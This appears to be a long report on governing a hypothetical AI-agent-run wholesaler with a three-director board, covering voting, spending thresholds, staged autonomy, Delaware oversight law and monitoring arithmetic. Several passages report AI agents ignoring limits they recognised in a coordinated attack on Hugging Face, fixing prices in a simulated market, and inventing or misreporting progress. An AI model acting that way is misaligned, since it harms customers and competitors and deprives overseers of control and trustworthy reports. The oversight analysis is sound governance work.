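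Large groups find it harder to communicate and coordinate, and this should also be true in an AI-run company. Small boards are also more likely to dismiss a chief executive who performs badly, according to NYU Stern's *Prof. David Yermack on the connection between a company's success* (2014). The invented company has no chief executive, but its directors may have to replace a model or supplier that performs badly. It is unknown whether small boards are quicker to do that.

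People ran the Finnish companies from day to day, and many of them were probably the owners, so the directors could ask them what was going on. The invented company's directors have no such colleagues, which favours a larger board. The research is therefore a good reason to avoid a board of eight, but a weak reason to prefer three directors to four or five.

### What a majority vote adds

Three directors can correct one another's mistakes. Suppose each is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, meaning that one director's mistake does not make another's more likely. The majority is right in two cases:

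- All three directors are right: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%.
- Exactly two are right: 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%.

The board is therefore right 89.6% of the time and makes about half as many mistakes as a single director would. Five directors would be right 94.2% of the time, but the extra two, at 8 hours each, would add 16 hours of work a week.

The benefit disappears if all three rely on the same AI summary. They all vote the wrong way whenever the summary is wrong, so the board is right only 80% of the time. If they rely on the summary for half their decisions and judge the rest independently, they are right 84.8% of the time. They can make their errors more independent by looking at different evidence. Before a vote on a new supplier, for example, one director could read the product documents, another could call a customer, and the third could read the agents' log. Each should write down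 a provisional answer before they talk.

Voting can also waste expertise. Suppose one director answers 95% of software questions correctly and the other two each answer 60% correctly. A majority vote would be right 81.6% of the time, which is worse than letting the expert decide alone. On such questions the other two should usually defer, unless the expert has something to gain from the answer.

### Who should sit on the board

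The invented company needs one director who knows laboratory supplies, one who knows law or finance, and one who understands the software. The first would ask whether a glove suits the acid that students will handle, a question that agents tend to overlook. The second would read the contracts and the insurance policy and notice if the company was running short of cash. The third would test the spending limits and judge whether a new model was ready. Each director also needs to know enough about another's field to cover for an absence.

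The technical director's job is the hardest to fit into 8 hours. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), assigns the board the task of setting the goals for using agents, the permitted uses and the rules for escalating problems. It leaves building, testing and monitoring to product teams, and security to a cybersecurity team. The invented company has no teams, so its directors must do this work or pay an outside firm for it.

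The consultancy Thoughtworks argues that every working agent needs a named person in charge, because accountability "cannot sit with a committee". A Delaware board is rather like a committee, since its members hold their power jointly. The invented company can meet both requirements by having the whole board set the limits and name one director to look after each group of agents. For example, the director who knows laboratory supplies could look after the buying agents.

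At least two of the three directors should be independent of both the founder and the AI supplier, because two votes carry a decision. A director who worked for the supplier would have a reason to play down its model's mistakes and to vote against replacing it. A director who owed her job to the founder might behave like one of LoPucki's nominees and approve whatever the founder wanted. A founder with most of the shares could still remove an independent director, but would have to do it openly.

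Some evidence supports independent boards in small companies. Reddy, Locke and Scrimgeour studied 71 small listed companies in New Zealand from 2001 to 2005 and found that those with independent boards and an audit committee, which checks the accounts, had a higher Tobin's Q. These companies had human managers for the directors to watch, so the finding supports independence in general more than any particular number of independent seats.

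### Pay, meetings and empty seats

If three directors each work 8 hours a week, they work 1,248 hours a year in total. At $100 an hour, they would cost about $125,000 a year, or 6% of the invented company's net assets. A fixed fee is better than a share of the profits, because a share would give the directors a reason to raise the agents' spending limits. Delaware lets directors set their own pay unless the company's certificate or bylaws restrict this, so the shareholders should insist on approving directors' pay.

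The board can make valid decisions at a meeting only if a minimum number of directors, called a quorum, attends. Under the Delaware Code the usual quorum is a majority of the seats, so two of the three directors can hold a meeting, but if only two attend, both must agree to any decision. The bylaws can lower the quorum to a third, but the invented company should not do this because one director could then act as the whole board. The directors can meet by video, but they can decide something by email without a meeting only if all three consent.

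If one director resigns or dies, the other two can carry on, but they will often deadlock. With the same 80% accuracy and independent errors, two directors agree on the right answer 64% of the time, agree on the wrong one 4% of the time, and split the remaining 32%. A proposal fails if the vote is tied, which does no harm when the proposal is to raise a spending limit but is more dangerous when it is to correct a faulty agent. Any one director should therefore be able to reduce the agents' powers or switch them off.

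The Delaware Code normally lets the remaining directors fill an empty seat, even if only one is left. The board should agree on a willing replacement while all three directors can still discuss it. Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian if two directors are deadlocked, the shareholders cannot resolve the matter, and the dispute threatens the business with irreparable harm. A lawsuit would be slow and expensive for a company of this size, and having the shareholders elect a third director would be much simpler.

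Staff at an ordinary company would soon notice if it lost its whole board, because they would need someone to sign things. AI agents might keep trading without a board. The invented company can prevent this by having the agents' spending authority expire each month unless two directors renew it.

### Dividing the decisions

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and irreversible actions, such as making payments and sending messages. Taken literally, this would require a director to approve much of what the invented company's agents do. However, IMDA accepts that continuous oversight is impractical at scale, and it also describes an arrangement in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. A wholesaler can sensibly use that arrangement.

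One of IMDA's case studies gives a method for deciding which work to keep for humans. Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, scored each type of request to its IT department on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review it. An agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the last 10%, which include changes to security and permissions. Dayos sells this kind of software and the case study gives no error rates, so it is better evidence that the method is workable than that it is safe.

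The Utah Office of AI Policy, which supervises trials of AI in medicine, applies a similar standard. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office is less willing to test a use of AI the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm would be to undo.

The table applies these tests to the invented company, assuming it normally spends about $15,000 a day on stock. The thresholds are examples, and a real board would set them from its own accounts.

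| Who decides | Decisions | Sample threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, freely | Collecting quotes, answering questions about orders, sending invoices at agreed prices | No spending | Someone can usually correct a mistake with another message |
| Agents, within limits | Buying from approved suppliers, giving discounts and refunds | $5,000 an order and $25,000 a day in total; discounts up to 10%; refunds up to $500 | A day of useless purchases would cost at most 1.25% of net assets |
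| One director | First orders from a new supplier, untested safety equipment, larger purchases | Any amount for new suppliers and safety equipment; otherwise $5,000 to $50,000 | Agents cannot inspect goods, and one informed person can check the documents |
| Full board | Major purchases, loans, contracts longer than a year, lawsuits, insurance, new lines of business, changes to the agents | Above $50,000, or any amount for the other items | One mistake could cost more than 2.5% of net assets or affect every later decision |

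The daily total matters as much as the limit on each order. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure, which leads other agents to reorder far too much. Each order might be below $5,000. A daily total would also catch an agent that split a $20,000 purchase into five smaller ones.

However, spending limits do not measure physical danger. The 400 boxes of gloves cost only $3,600 but could injure several students and lead to claims of $600,000. Under the rules in the table, this order would go to a director both because the supplier is new and because gloves are safety equipment. If the data sheet showed that the gloves resisted acid for only ten minutes, a director who knew laboratory work would probably notice.

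The board can formally give one director this power because the Delaware Code allows single-member board committees. That provision does not settle whether the directors meet their legal duties when they hand the routine decisions to software.

Thoughtworks also recommends a list of things an agent must never do. The invented company's list could include editing the log and discussing prices with competitors, which agents did in Andon Labs' simulated market. No director should be able to approve an exception to either rule.

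### Changes to the agents themselves

The full board should decide on any change to the model the agents run on, their goals or their permissions, because a bad change affects every later purchase, not just one.

A new model may score better on every benchmark and still handle the company's suppliers differently. Before approving one, the directors could run it on last month's orders without letting it send anything, and review each case where its choice differed from the old model's. Because the company rents its AI, the provider might update the model without asking. The contract should require the provider to give notice of updates, and preferably let the company keep the old version while it tests the new one.

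A change to the agents' goal can harm the company, even if it takes only one sentence and seems minor. If the directors told the sales agents to double revenue instead of keeping a 15% profit margin, the agents could do this by selling gloves for less than they cost. A discount limit would slow this down, but the agents would still be working towards something the company does not want.

Permissions need the strictest control, because an agent that can raise its own spending limit effectively has no limit. IMDA suggests as a rule of thumb that people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Under that rule, a director who can approve purchases of up to $50,000 could raise the agents' limit to $50,000. The invented company should be stricter, because approving one large order is much less risky than letting agents place such orders at any time.

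Limits also have to work even if an agent tries to get around them. Thoughtworks describes the July attack on Hugging Face, in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents used an unapproved channel to coordinate and directed about 700 agents to attack the company. Some wrote that their actions were out of scope or harmful but continued anyway, which shows that an agent can recognise a limit and still ignore it. The episode does not show how agents usually behave in a business, because some safeguards were off or ineffective and some of the tasks encouraged agents to look for another route.

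The bank or the payment software should refuse any payment above $5,000 by the buying agents, because telling the agents not to exceed that amount is not enough. Only the directors should hold the passwords that change the limit. IMDA likewise prefers access controls to written instructions, which an agent may bypass or "forget". Access controls should also stop an agent from creating another agent with more authority than its own.

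### Widening the agents' powers in stages

A board that starts with tight limits needs a way to relax them. IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually, and Utah has attached numbers to the idea. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a start-up, began a one-year pilot there in which its app prescribes acne treatments without a doctor writing the prescription. The app can choose from only eight medicines, all of which patients put on their skin. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages:

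1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them every week.
3. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

The Utah Office of AI Policy describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Before a pilot of this kind can move to the second stage, the physicians must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not have missed any "hard stop", a rule that excludes certain patients, such as those who are pregnant or under 18. A company that misses a benchmark does not advance, however long it has been running. After a severe adverse event, physicians must again review everything.

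Utah's medical licensing board chose a physician who now oversees Nolla's reviews. The licensing board had complained that the state did not consult it about an earlier pilot by Doctronic, which renews existing prescriptions. Nolla met the licensing board before launching its own pilot. The Nolla pilot is a useful model for organising the stages, but after only two months it cannot yet show how safe they are.

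The invented company could use the same stages for first orders from new suppliers. A director would approve the first 100 in advance. The agents would then place the next 400 on their own within the usual spending limits, and a director would review those orders every week. After that, the directors would check a tenth of the orders each month. Before starting, the company could test the agents on old orders whose results it knows. Nolla ran more than 10,000 test cases before its launch, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

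The agents could have a perfect record over 100 orders and still be prone to serious mistakes. If they made one in 3% of orders, they would still have about a 5% chance of making none in the first 100 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). That risk may be acceptable for paper towels, but it is too high for safety equipment, because a student may already be wearing the gloves by the time of a weekly review. Orders for untested safety equipment should therefore stay in the first stage, whatever the agents' record with other goods.

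Utah originally let Doctronic advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now requires 250 for each group of medicines. The invented company should count each type of product separately too, because an agent that has placed 100 good orders for notebooks may still be bad at buying solvents. The count should start again when the board changes the model, although a shorter first stage may be enough if the new model made similar choices on past orders.

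The directors will sometimes disagree with an agent simply because the choice is close. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to measure how often two human reviewers disagree and compare that with how often the AI disagrees with a human reviewer. Two of the invented company's directors could judge the same 50 orders separately. If they disagreed with each other on four, an agent that differed from one of them on four would be doing about as well as a colleague, though the board should still ask what would have happened if the agent had been wrong.

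## What the directors owe and when they are personally liable

The three directors can leave routine trade to AI agents, but they still owe the company duties of care and loyalty. In Delaware, a director who supervises the agents honestly is unlikely to have to pay damages, even if the agents cause serious harm. She runs a serious risk of personal liability if she makes no attempt to supervise them or ignores clear warnings that they are breaking the law.

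### Care, loyalty and business judgment

Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law. Care means gathering the important facts and thinking about them before deciding. Loyalty means acting honestly in the company's interests. A director who approved a contract for AI agents without reading it would be careless, and one who approved it while secretly owning the supplier would be disloyal.

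Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors acted loyally, in good faith and on adequate information. Unless a claimant disproves this, a court will not replace the board's decision with its own. Suppose the directors study the sales figures, let the agents spend $20,000 on a new brand of notebook, and nobody buys it. The decision was bad, but the directors do not owe the company $20,000.

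A careless director is often not liable, because a claimant must prove gross negligence. In Delaware company law, that means conduct close to recklessness, as the judge Morgan Zurn explains in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026).

The UK standard is stricter. Under sections 172 to 174 of the Companies Act 2006, a director must do what she honestly thinks will make the company succeed for its shareholders, use her own independent judgment, and show reasonable care, skill and diligence. She must meet the standard of a reasonably diligent person in the same job, and a higher one if she has special expertise. A software specialist on a UK board could therefore be liable for missing an agent's fault that her colleagues could not have noticed, and the company would not have to prove gross negligence.

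### How much a board may delegate

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code lets a board direct a business without running it, but the board cannot give away its power to decide. In *Ownership and Trust*, Langenbucher (2025) imagines a board that commits itself, formally or in practice, to doing whatever an AI system recommends. She expects courts to treat that commitment like a promise to obey a human outsider, because it leaves the directors no discretion. The quality of the advice makes no difference, since the shareholders elected the directors and not the adviser.

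Langenbucher argues that directors can rely on a system that nobody can explain, as long as they weigh its output along with everything else they know. Few directors know how satellite navigation works, but they can still decide where to go. Some scholars take the stricter view that directors abdicate their role whenever they rely on such a system.

The invented company's directors mostly delegate work to the agents rather than ask them for advice. Langenbucher discusses such delegation only briefly and treats it as an ordinary business judgment. The board has to consider whether the product suits the task, what its errors would cost and how to monitor it after the purchase. Letting agents place orders of up to $5,000 with approved suppliers fits well within that kind of judgment. The board's decision would be much harder to defend if its contract with the AI provider prevented it from changing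 the agents' instructions.

A board has less freedom when legal compliance is at stake. Langenbucher gives the example of a lender whose AI model decides who gets a loan. The programmers tell the model to ignore sex and religion, but it may infer them from first names or from what people do on Saturdays. The lender's board cannot weigh the profit from unlawful discrimination against the likely cost of lawsuits the way it would weigh the risk of an unpopular product. Likewise, the invented company's board may take a business risk on notebooks but cannot treat price fixing as a business risk.

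Langenbucher therefore proposes that courts examine a decision more closely the more it concerns legal compliance and the more the board relied on outside help. This is one scholar's proposal, but it gives directors a sensible way to divide their time. They can accept an agent's sales forecast with little checking, but should check carefully before accepting its conclusion that a shipment of solvents is legal.

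UK directors may delegate too, but they have to supervise. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 because of losses a trader had hidden. An English court later barred three former Barings directors from running companies because they had not supervised the trader properly. They had accepted reports of large profits without finding out how he made them, and a board could easily do the same with an AI agent.

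### Relying on an agent's report

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, employees or board committees, or on an outside expert. The company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care, and the director must reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. Good faith is the most important and trickiest of these requirements, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018).

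An AI agent is not an officer or an employee, and it does not seem to qualify as an outside expert, because the section refers to "any other person". The directors' best argument is that an agent's report is one of the company's records. This is persuasive for a list of payments that matches the bank statements. It is much less persuasive for an agent's opinion that a glove is safe, because saving an opinion as a record does not make it reliable. Directors who knew that agents sometimes invent progress, as HurumoAI's agents did, would also find it harder to show good faith.

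Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, asks whether an AI system is just another expert and argues that we need to rethink rules that assume humans make the decisions. Until legislators or courts do so, directors can get the protection of section 141(e) by relying on a person rather than directly on the agent. An outside laboratory that tests the gloves is an expert under that section. The director who serves as president could also check an agent's report and present it as her own, and the other two directors could then rely on her as an officer.

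A director who loses this protection is liable only if the claimant proves gross negligence or bad faith. Accepting a thin report can amount to gross negligence. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by its chief executive and without seeing the contract. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to protect them and found them grossly negligent. A board that sold the invented company based on a one-page AI summary would take much the same risk.

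German courts expect directors to test the advice they receive. Langenbucher describes a 2011 case in which executives relied on a plan for issuing new shares from a lawyer who also sat on the company's supervisory board. The plan turned out to be illegal, and the court held that the executives should have checked whether the advice was plausible. Checking AI reports in the same way is a good habit for directors in any country. A director who knows laboratory work can't retrace how an AI agent chose a glove, but she can notice that a glove that resists acid for only ten minutes won't protect someone during an hour-long experiment.

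### The oversight duty

Most of the invented company's risks come from decisions that no director makes, and the oversight duty covers these. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes two ways a board can breach this duty. It can fail to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In both cases, the claimant must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

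Lawyers call these Caremark claims, after *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), which Chancellor Allen decided. Employees of Caremark, a health-care company, had allegedly broken federal and state law, and the company paid about $250 million after a four-year investigation. Shareholders argued that the directors should have monitored the company more closely. Allen thought the claim was weak because the directors appeared to have followed procedures for informing themselves, and he approved a settlement in which they paid nothing. He also wrote that a board must try in good faith to ensure that a reporting system exists.

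The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, and shareholders sued fifteen current and former directors, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *The AmSouth Litigation* (2020). Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter* explains that the bank had policies for reporting suspicious transactions, but an employee had not followed them. The court dismissed the case, holding that when there are no warnings, good faith depends on whether the directors tried to set up a reasonable reporting system, not on whether the system caught everything. The court also treated oversight as part of the duty of loyalty instead of the duty of care, which matters because Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

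*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) involved a board that apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. Blue Bell made only ice cream, and in 2015 bacteria in its products killed three people. Its board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no process that required managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board's minutes didn't mention them. Blue Bell argued that it had followed the government's hygiene rules and that managers discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because the directors had apparently made no effort to monitor the one risk that could destroy the company.

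The first Boeing case was similar. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Zurn allowed a claim against the directors to proceed because, on the facts alleged, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and the board did not discuss it regularly. The case settled for $237.5 million, which went to Boeing. The company also created a board safety committee and promised that at least three directors would have relevant expertise.

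In the McDonald's case, the directors did receive warnings, and shareholders claimed that the directors had ignored widespread sexual harassment at the company. In 2023 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, dismissed the claim against the directors because they had responded, for example by hiring consultants and introducing new training. Courts presume that such a response was in good faith, even if it did not work well. Earlier that year, the court had ruled that officers also owe a duty of oversight, so the invented company's president owes it both as an officer and as a director.

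The second Boeing case came after the reforms. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair, failed to put them back and made no record of removing them. Shareholders listed 95 pages of reports to the board as warnings it had ignored. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Zurn reasoned that treating all those reports as evidence of disloyalty would punish directors for keeping themselves informed.

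### Why most of these claims fail

Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win (*Duty of Oversight*, 2026). One reason is that a warning counts as a "red flag" only if it reaches the directors, points to something similar to what later went wrong, and is clear enough that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. In the second Boeing case, many of the reports concerned loose debris, inexperienced staff or late parts. Zurn compared these to yellow flags because they described general risks that managers were already working on.

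Courts also distinguish business risks from legal ones. Directors have wide discretion over how much risk the company takes with products and prices, but they may not knowingly let it break the law. No Delaware court has yet held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk. Shareholders would therefore have a very weak claim against the directors if an agent filled the warehouse with unsaleable candles.

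Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle. They usually bring these claims in a derivative suit, on behalf of the company, and any damages go to the company. They must first ask the board to sue, or show with specific facts that too many directors could not judge the matter impartially. They have to show this early in the case, relying mainly on public information and on company records, which Delaware law gives them a right to inspect.

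The obstacle is easier to overcome in a company with three directors, because only two of them need to be compromised. A founder who held most of the shares could also replace the board and have the new directors sue the old ones. If the company went bankrupt, a trustee acting for its creditors could sue the directors.

Courts have allowed some recent oversight claims to proceed. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss oversight claims concerning the drug maker Teligent, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). Another ruling held that directors and senior officers may be liable for failing to respond in good faith to clear signs of sexual misconduct at work, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026). An $8 billion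 claim against directors and officers of Meta, which owns Facebook, went to trial in July 2025, and the parties settled on the second day. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, it was perhaps the first oversight claim against a public company's director to reach trial.

### No ruling yet on AI

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. They expect courts to apply existing principles, and note that it is often hard to tell why an AI system made a decision, which complicates both monitoring and investigation.

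Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that in 2026 the top judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery granted a partial judgment in a fraud case about inflated claims for an AI product. Someone who attracts investors by presenting AI as a working product when it is not could be liable. The invented company's directors should therefore be careful about telling investors that agents "run everything" if a director approves every new supplier.

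### Three versions of the invented board

Suppose the directors set up no reporting system. They read a monthly profit figure and never open the log. An unsuitable glove then injures several students, whose claims total $600,000. A court could well find bad faith, even if the directors argued that the log was a reporting system, because 4,000 lines a day that nobody reads are no better than the test results that never reached Blue Bell's board. The directors' best defence is that industrial gloves are less closely regulated than food, so supplying an unsuitable one was a business risk. The directors could owe the company the whole $600,000 if the insurer refused to pay, but if it paid the students in full, the company would have little loss to recover.

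This board could have protected itself with little effort. Delaware courts accept a genuine attempt at a reasonable monitoring system, so a weekly list of injuries, complaints and legal letters, with time set aside to discuss it, would probably have been enough. Some of that information should come from sources other than the agents, such as an email address that customers can use to reach a director.

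Suppose the board has a good system but ignores it. For three months in a row, the directors receive monthly reports that a sales agent is agreeing prices with a competitor. They see that profits are up and do nothing. The company later pays $900,000 in fines and damages. This is the strongest of the three cases against directors, because the reports specifically warned of the crime that led to the loss. A court could order any one director to pay the full $900,000 if the others could not contribute. That is more than 21 times the $41,600 she would earn in a year at $100 an hour.

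If the directors had discussed the reports and decided that the profits were worth the risk, their position would be even worse. In a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy, the Court of Chancery held that directors who knowingly make a company break the law for profit are not being loyal to it.

In the third version, the directors review a list of incidents every week, approve each new safety product and have a laboratory test a sample. The supplier later switches to a cheaper material without telling anyone, and the spot checks miss it. The directors would almost certainly owe nothing. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, emphasise that Delaware judges do not assume a disaster must be the board's fault. The result would probably be the same if one director had skimmed the data sheet and missed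 the words "ten minutes", since one slip is rarely gross negligence. In the UK, that slip might make her liable.

The students could still claim against the company in all three versions, and they could bring a separate claim against a director who had personally done wrong.

### Exculpation, indemnity and insurance

Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. Lawyers call this exculpation. The founder must put an exculpation clause in the certificate of incorporation, and the clause does not cover anything that happened before it took effect. It cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of the law or an improper personal benefit. It applies only to claims by the company and its shareholders, so it would not stop an injured student from suing.

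The clause also cannot protect an officer against a claim by the company or on its behalf. The director who is also president could therefore be liable for gross negligence as president when her two colleagues would owe nothing. Nor does the clause cover unlawful dividends. If an AI agent overstated the company's assets and the directors negligently paid out too much, they might have to repay the money themselves.

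Indemnity means the company pays a director's costs or damages. Section 145 allows this if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company's interests. When an outsider sues her, the company may cover legal costs, settlements and damages. In a derivative suit it may cover only her legal costs, because otherwise the company would be paying damages to itself. If she wins, the company must pay her costs. It may also pay them during the case, provided she promises to repay the money if she turns out not to qualify.

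Under the statute, directors who are not being sued decide whether she qualifies. A claim about oversight would probably name all three directors, in which case an independent lawyer or the shareholders would decide instead. A founder with most of the shares could therefore end up making the decision. A director would be wise to get a written right to payment before she joins.

Indemnity also protects directors only up to what the company can pay. A $5 million judgment would bankrupt the invented company, leaving it unable to cover its directors' losses. Its $1 million liability policy covers claims by people the company has harmed, so the directors need a policy of their own. Delaware lets the company buy one, even for losses that it could not legally indemnify. Insurers funded the $237.5 million Boeing settlement.

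| Protection | Honest but grossly negligent director | Director who acted in bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| Exculpation | Owes no damages to the company or its shareholders, if the certificate has the clause | None |
| Indemnity, derivative suit | Legal costs only, and after a finding of liability only if a court agrees | None |
| Indemnity, outsider's claim | Costs, settlements and damages, if she reasonably believed she was serving the company | None |
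| Directors' insurance | Usually costs, settlements and damages, up to the policy limit | Depends on the policy, which commonly excludes deliberate fraud and crime once a court has made a final finding |

Legal costs usually count towards the insurance policy's limit, so a long case can use up the cover before any settlement. The directors should check that the policy does not exclude claims arising from AI, because nearly every claim at an AI-run company would fall under that exclusion. UK companies may also buy this insurance, but the Companies Act voids any clause that excuses a director from liability for negligence.

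### Will the duty to check agents disappear?

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) argues that directors will need to check less as AI improves. Fagan imagines a company whose software prepares tax returns and updates itself when the tax code changes. At first, the board might have human specialists check each update. Once the software was better than the specialists, the directors could meet their duties just by making sure it stayed better.

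Fagan's and Langenbucher's views are more compatible than they seem. Langenbucher wants directors to keep the power to overrule an AI system, and Fagan wants to spare them from checking all its work. A board can do both. The invented company's directors, for example, leave repeat orders to the agents but keep the power to stop them.

Fagan accepts that human oversight remains essential wherever people can still compete with AI, including at monitoring. By that test, the invented company's directors cannot stop supervising yet, because current models fall short of Epoch AI's employee standard and sometimes misreport their own mistakes.

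Even an agent that outperforms people may be worth checking, because a director can catch errors that the agent misses. Suppose an agent chooses the wrong safety product once in 200 orders, each mistake costs $50,000 on average, and a director's check catches half of them. Each check then saves an average of $125 (1/200 × 1/2 × $50,000). If it takes half an hour at $100 an hour, it costs $50 and is worth doing, even if the director would choose worse products than the agent on her own. If the agent made fewer than one mistake in 500 orders, checking would cost more than it saved. A board can therefore judge whether to check an agent's work better from its error rate and the cost of its mistakes than from whether it outperforms people.

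Fagan's argument is weakest on obeying the law. He suggests that directors may trust a subordinate, human or software, as long as they have good-faith reasons for confidence. He cites a 1963 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court cleared the directors of the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers, whose employees had fixed prices, because nothing had made the directors suspicious. In Caremark, however, Allen refused to read that decision as meaning that a board needs no reporting system until it suspects something. Unlike a spreadsheet, an agent can also be excellent at selling gloves and still fix prices, as agents did in Andon Labs' simulated market, so skill at the task is not a good enough reason to stop looking for violations.

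Better AI might raise what directors owe. *Quantum AI and the Future of Corporate Law* argues that because software can help directors foresee so many risks, it may no longer be defensible to hold them liable only for gross negligence or an utter failure of oversight. Delaware has not changed its standard. But if a second AI system could cheaply read all 4,000 daily actions and flag messages to competitors, directors who had heard of it and never considered using it would find it harder to claim they made a real effort.

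## How much three people can supervise

Delaware law expects the directors to make a genuine effort to supervise the agents, but the three directors have only 24 hours a week between them, and the agents take 20,000 actions a week. The directors cannot check every action, so they need software to select most of what they read. Recent studies suggest that they would still miss many of the faults in it.

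### The arithmetic

If the directors spread their 24 hours a week evenly, they have about 4.3 seconds for each action, which is enough to read a line of the log. A proper check takes longer. To check the glove order, a director would have to open the supplier's data sheet and compare it with what the university asked for. If that takes six minutes, the directors can check 240 actions a week, or 1.2% of the total, provided they do nothing else. Checking everything would take 2,000 hours a week, the work of 50 full-time employees.

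Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, or 20 a week. A random sample of 240 has about a 21% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.988^20). In roughly four weeks out of five, the directors would find nothing, and they could conclude little from that. Even if the agents took 250 harmful actions a week, the sample would still have about a 5% chance of missing them all.

Now suppose an automatic monitor reads every action and flags 90% of the harmful ones, along with 1% of the harmless ones:

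- Harmful actions flagged: 0.90 × 20 = 18.
- Harmless actions flagged: 0.01 × 19,980 ≈ 200.

The directors get 218 flags, which take 21.8 hours to check. This is a large improvement, because 18 of the 20 harmful actions now reach a person. However, only about one flag in 12 identifies a harmful action, and checking them all leaves the directors 2.2 hours for meetings, contracts and the decisions they have reserved for themselves.

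The workload depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. If the monitor flagged 2% of harmless actions instead of 1%, the directors would face 418 flags and nearly 42 hours of work. At 0.1%, they would face 38 flags and under four hours of work. Hospital laboratories have the same problem with software that looks for rare errors, such as a blood sample labelled with the wrong patient's name. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* warns that a slightly higher false-alarm rate can leave staff with many more alerts to investigate by hand.

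Reviewers make mistakes too. The table shows what happens if the directors recognise only 70% of the real problems they look at, and if the company then grows tenfold.

| Situation | Harmful actions a week | Items to check | Items the directors can check | Harmful actions they stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, perfect reviewers | 20 | 20,000 | 240 | 0.24 on average |
| Monitor, perfect reviewers | 20 | 218 | 218 | 18 |
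| Monitor, reviewers recognise 70% | 20 | 218 | 218 | About 13 |
| The same with ten times the volume | 200 | 2,178 | 240 | About 14 |

When the volume grows tenfold, the directors stop about one more harmful action a week, but the number they miss rises from 7 to 186. The agents could grow the business that much in a few months, and the directors' week would look the same to them because they would still be checking about as many flags as they had time for.

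The share of harmful actions stopped can also be a poor measure of the loss prevented. Suppose 19 of the week's 20 harmful actions cost $200 each, and the other is a glove order that leads to $600,000 in claims. A system that stops the 19 but misses the glove order has a 95% success rate and prevents 0.6% of the loss. The monitor and the 70% reviewers together have a 63% chance (0.9 × 0.7) of stopping the glove order. The directors should therefore check the flagged actions that could do the most damage first, and should have to approve any untested safety equipment even if the monitor doesn't flag it.

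### How well people check AI agents

The 70% figure is probably too high. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people with at least basic programming skills work with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic tests missed. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults, or 39%. At that rate, the invented company's directors would stop 7 harmful actions a week instead of 13.

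The participants rarely knew that they had missed a fault. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the fault and 10.8 minutes on those where they fixed it. They must have spent some of the extra time on the repair, but a six-minute review still looks short. At 10.8 minutes each, 218 flags would take 39 hours.

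Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but in only 35 did they test the right thing closely enough to produce evidence of the fault, and in five of those they misread the evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. For the invented company, these results suggest sending each flag to the director who knows the subject, with a specific question such as "Does this glove resist the acid for longer than the experiment lasts?" rather than "Is this order all right?"

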